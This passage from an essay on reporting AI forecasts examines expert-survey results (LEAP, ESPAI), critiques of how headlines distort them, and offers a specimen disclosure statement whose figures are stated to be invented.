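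LEAP shows how to do this with a larger panel. To measure how much people had changed their minds, the Forecasting Research Institute compared answers only from the 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. Panelists spread their probability over the levels AI might reach by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' mean rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

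Because the same people answered both times, new members can't explain the rise. The Institute also published changes that the mean doesn't show. Fifteen percent of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by as much. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Nobody knows whether the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, so the rise of 0.20 is better evidence of the direction of change than of its size. People who stopped answering might also have changed their minds differently from those who stayed, so a publisher should print the dropouts' first answers to let readers judge how unusual those people were.

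### What headlines leave out

In January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure was the median answer in the 2023 ESPAI, so half the respondents had given 5% or more. The headlines didn't mention this, or that the question also covered similarly severe disempowerment and set no deadline.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions presupposed the danger and, in some, respondents had to assume that HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey included no explanation of how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had not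 invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed to its funding from groups connected with Effective Altruism.

Katja Grace replied on behalf of AI Impacts that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. The team had also invited more people and added conferences since its earlier surveys. On the funding, she said that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought.

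Van Erven's objection is the hardest to answer, because respondents who imagine different mechanisms are in effect answering different questions. Dietterich's objection applies less to the 5% figure, because the question behind it asked about future AI advances in general, and anyone who thought HLMI impossible could answer 0%. But none of the critics showed that a better survey would produce a lower number. The magazine's headline therefore overclaimed too when it said the survey "exaggerates" the risk, while the line beneath it says only that the survey "may have been biased".

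A general publication can give a full report. When Portfolio covered the 2024 ESPAI, it gave the complete question, the number of invitations and replies, and a warning that the answers were already more than 18 months old.

In late 2025, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* relied on LEAP's 23% for rapid progress by 2030. That figure was an expected share of votes, not a probability. The article also compared it with claims by Amodei, Musk and Altman about different kinds of AI and different years. Even a 23% probability would have been high enough for a government to prepare for such an event.

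A year later, Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, ran under a headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A person who gives superintelligence a 3% chance of arriving next year could agree with this headline without disputing the earlier one, but someone who saw only the two headlines would think that experts had reversed their position. The small shift in LEAP's matched sample, which ended in May 2026, is better evidence of how much experts as a group have changed their views.

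Publishers can also leave out important reasoning when they summarize their own reports. Good Judgment noticed that the Institute's blog had called superforecasters the "most bullish" group about AI forecasting because their median year for AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline was 2028. The full report added that many forecasters thought beating the baseline might overstate AI's ability, for the reasons Good Judgment later raised. The blog mentioned that people disagreed about the significance of such a result, but not why.

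A publisher can't control headlines, but she can write a short statement that is easy to copy whole and hard to shorten without an obvious gap. The following specimen uses invented figures:

> **1 June 2027.** Our panel gives a 27% chance that by 31 December 2035 an AI system on general sale will outperform strong professionals of 2025 on at least 90% of the listed tasks in each of twenty listed office occupations, at no more than five times the cost of their labor. Seven independent judges will decide whether this has happened. The twelve panel members, whose names and answers we attach, are four people from AI companies, four from universities or public institutes, two from non-profit or government bodies, and two economists. The figure is the equally weighted mean of their second-round answers, a rule we fixed before asking them. Their answers range from 2% to 80%. In December the figure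 was 25%. The mean for the ten members who answered both times rose from 26% to 27%, and the rest of the change comes from replacing two members. A forecasting platform's estimate for the same question is 40% today, which we have not included in ours. On the panel's 14 questions with known outcomes, its average Brier score is 0.19, compared with 0.17 for a simple trend projection. None of those questions was about AGI. Five members own shares in AI developers, and two receive grants from a foundation concerned with AI risk, which also funds this panel.
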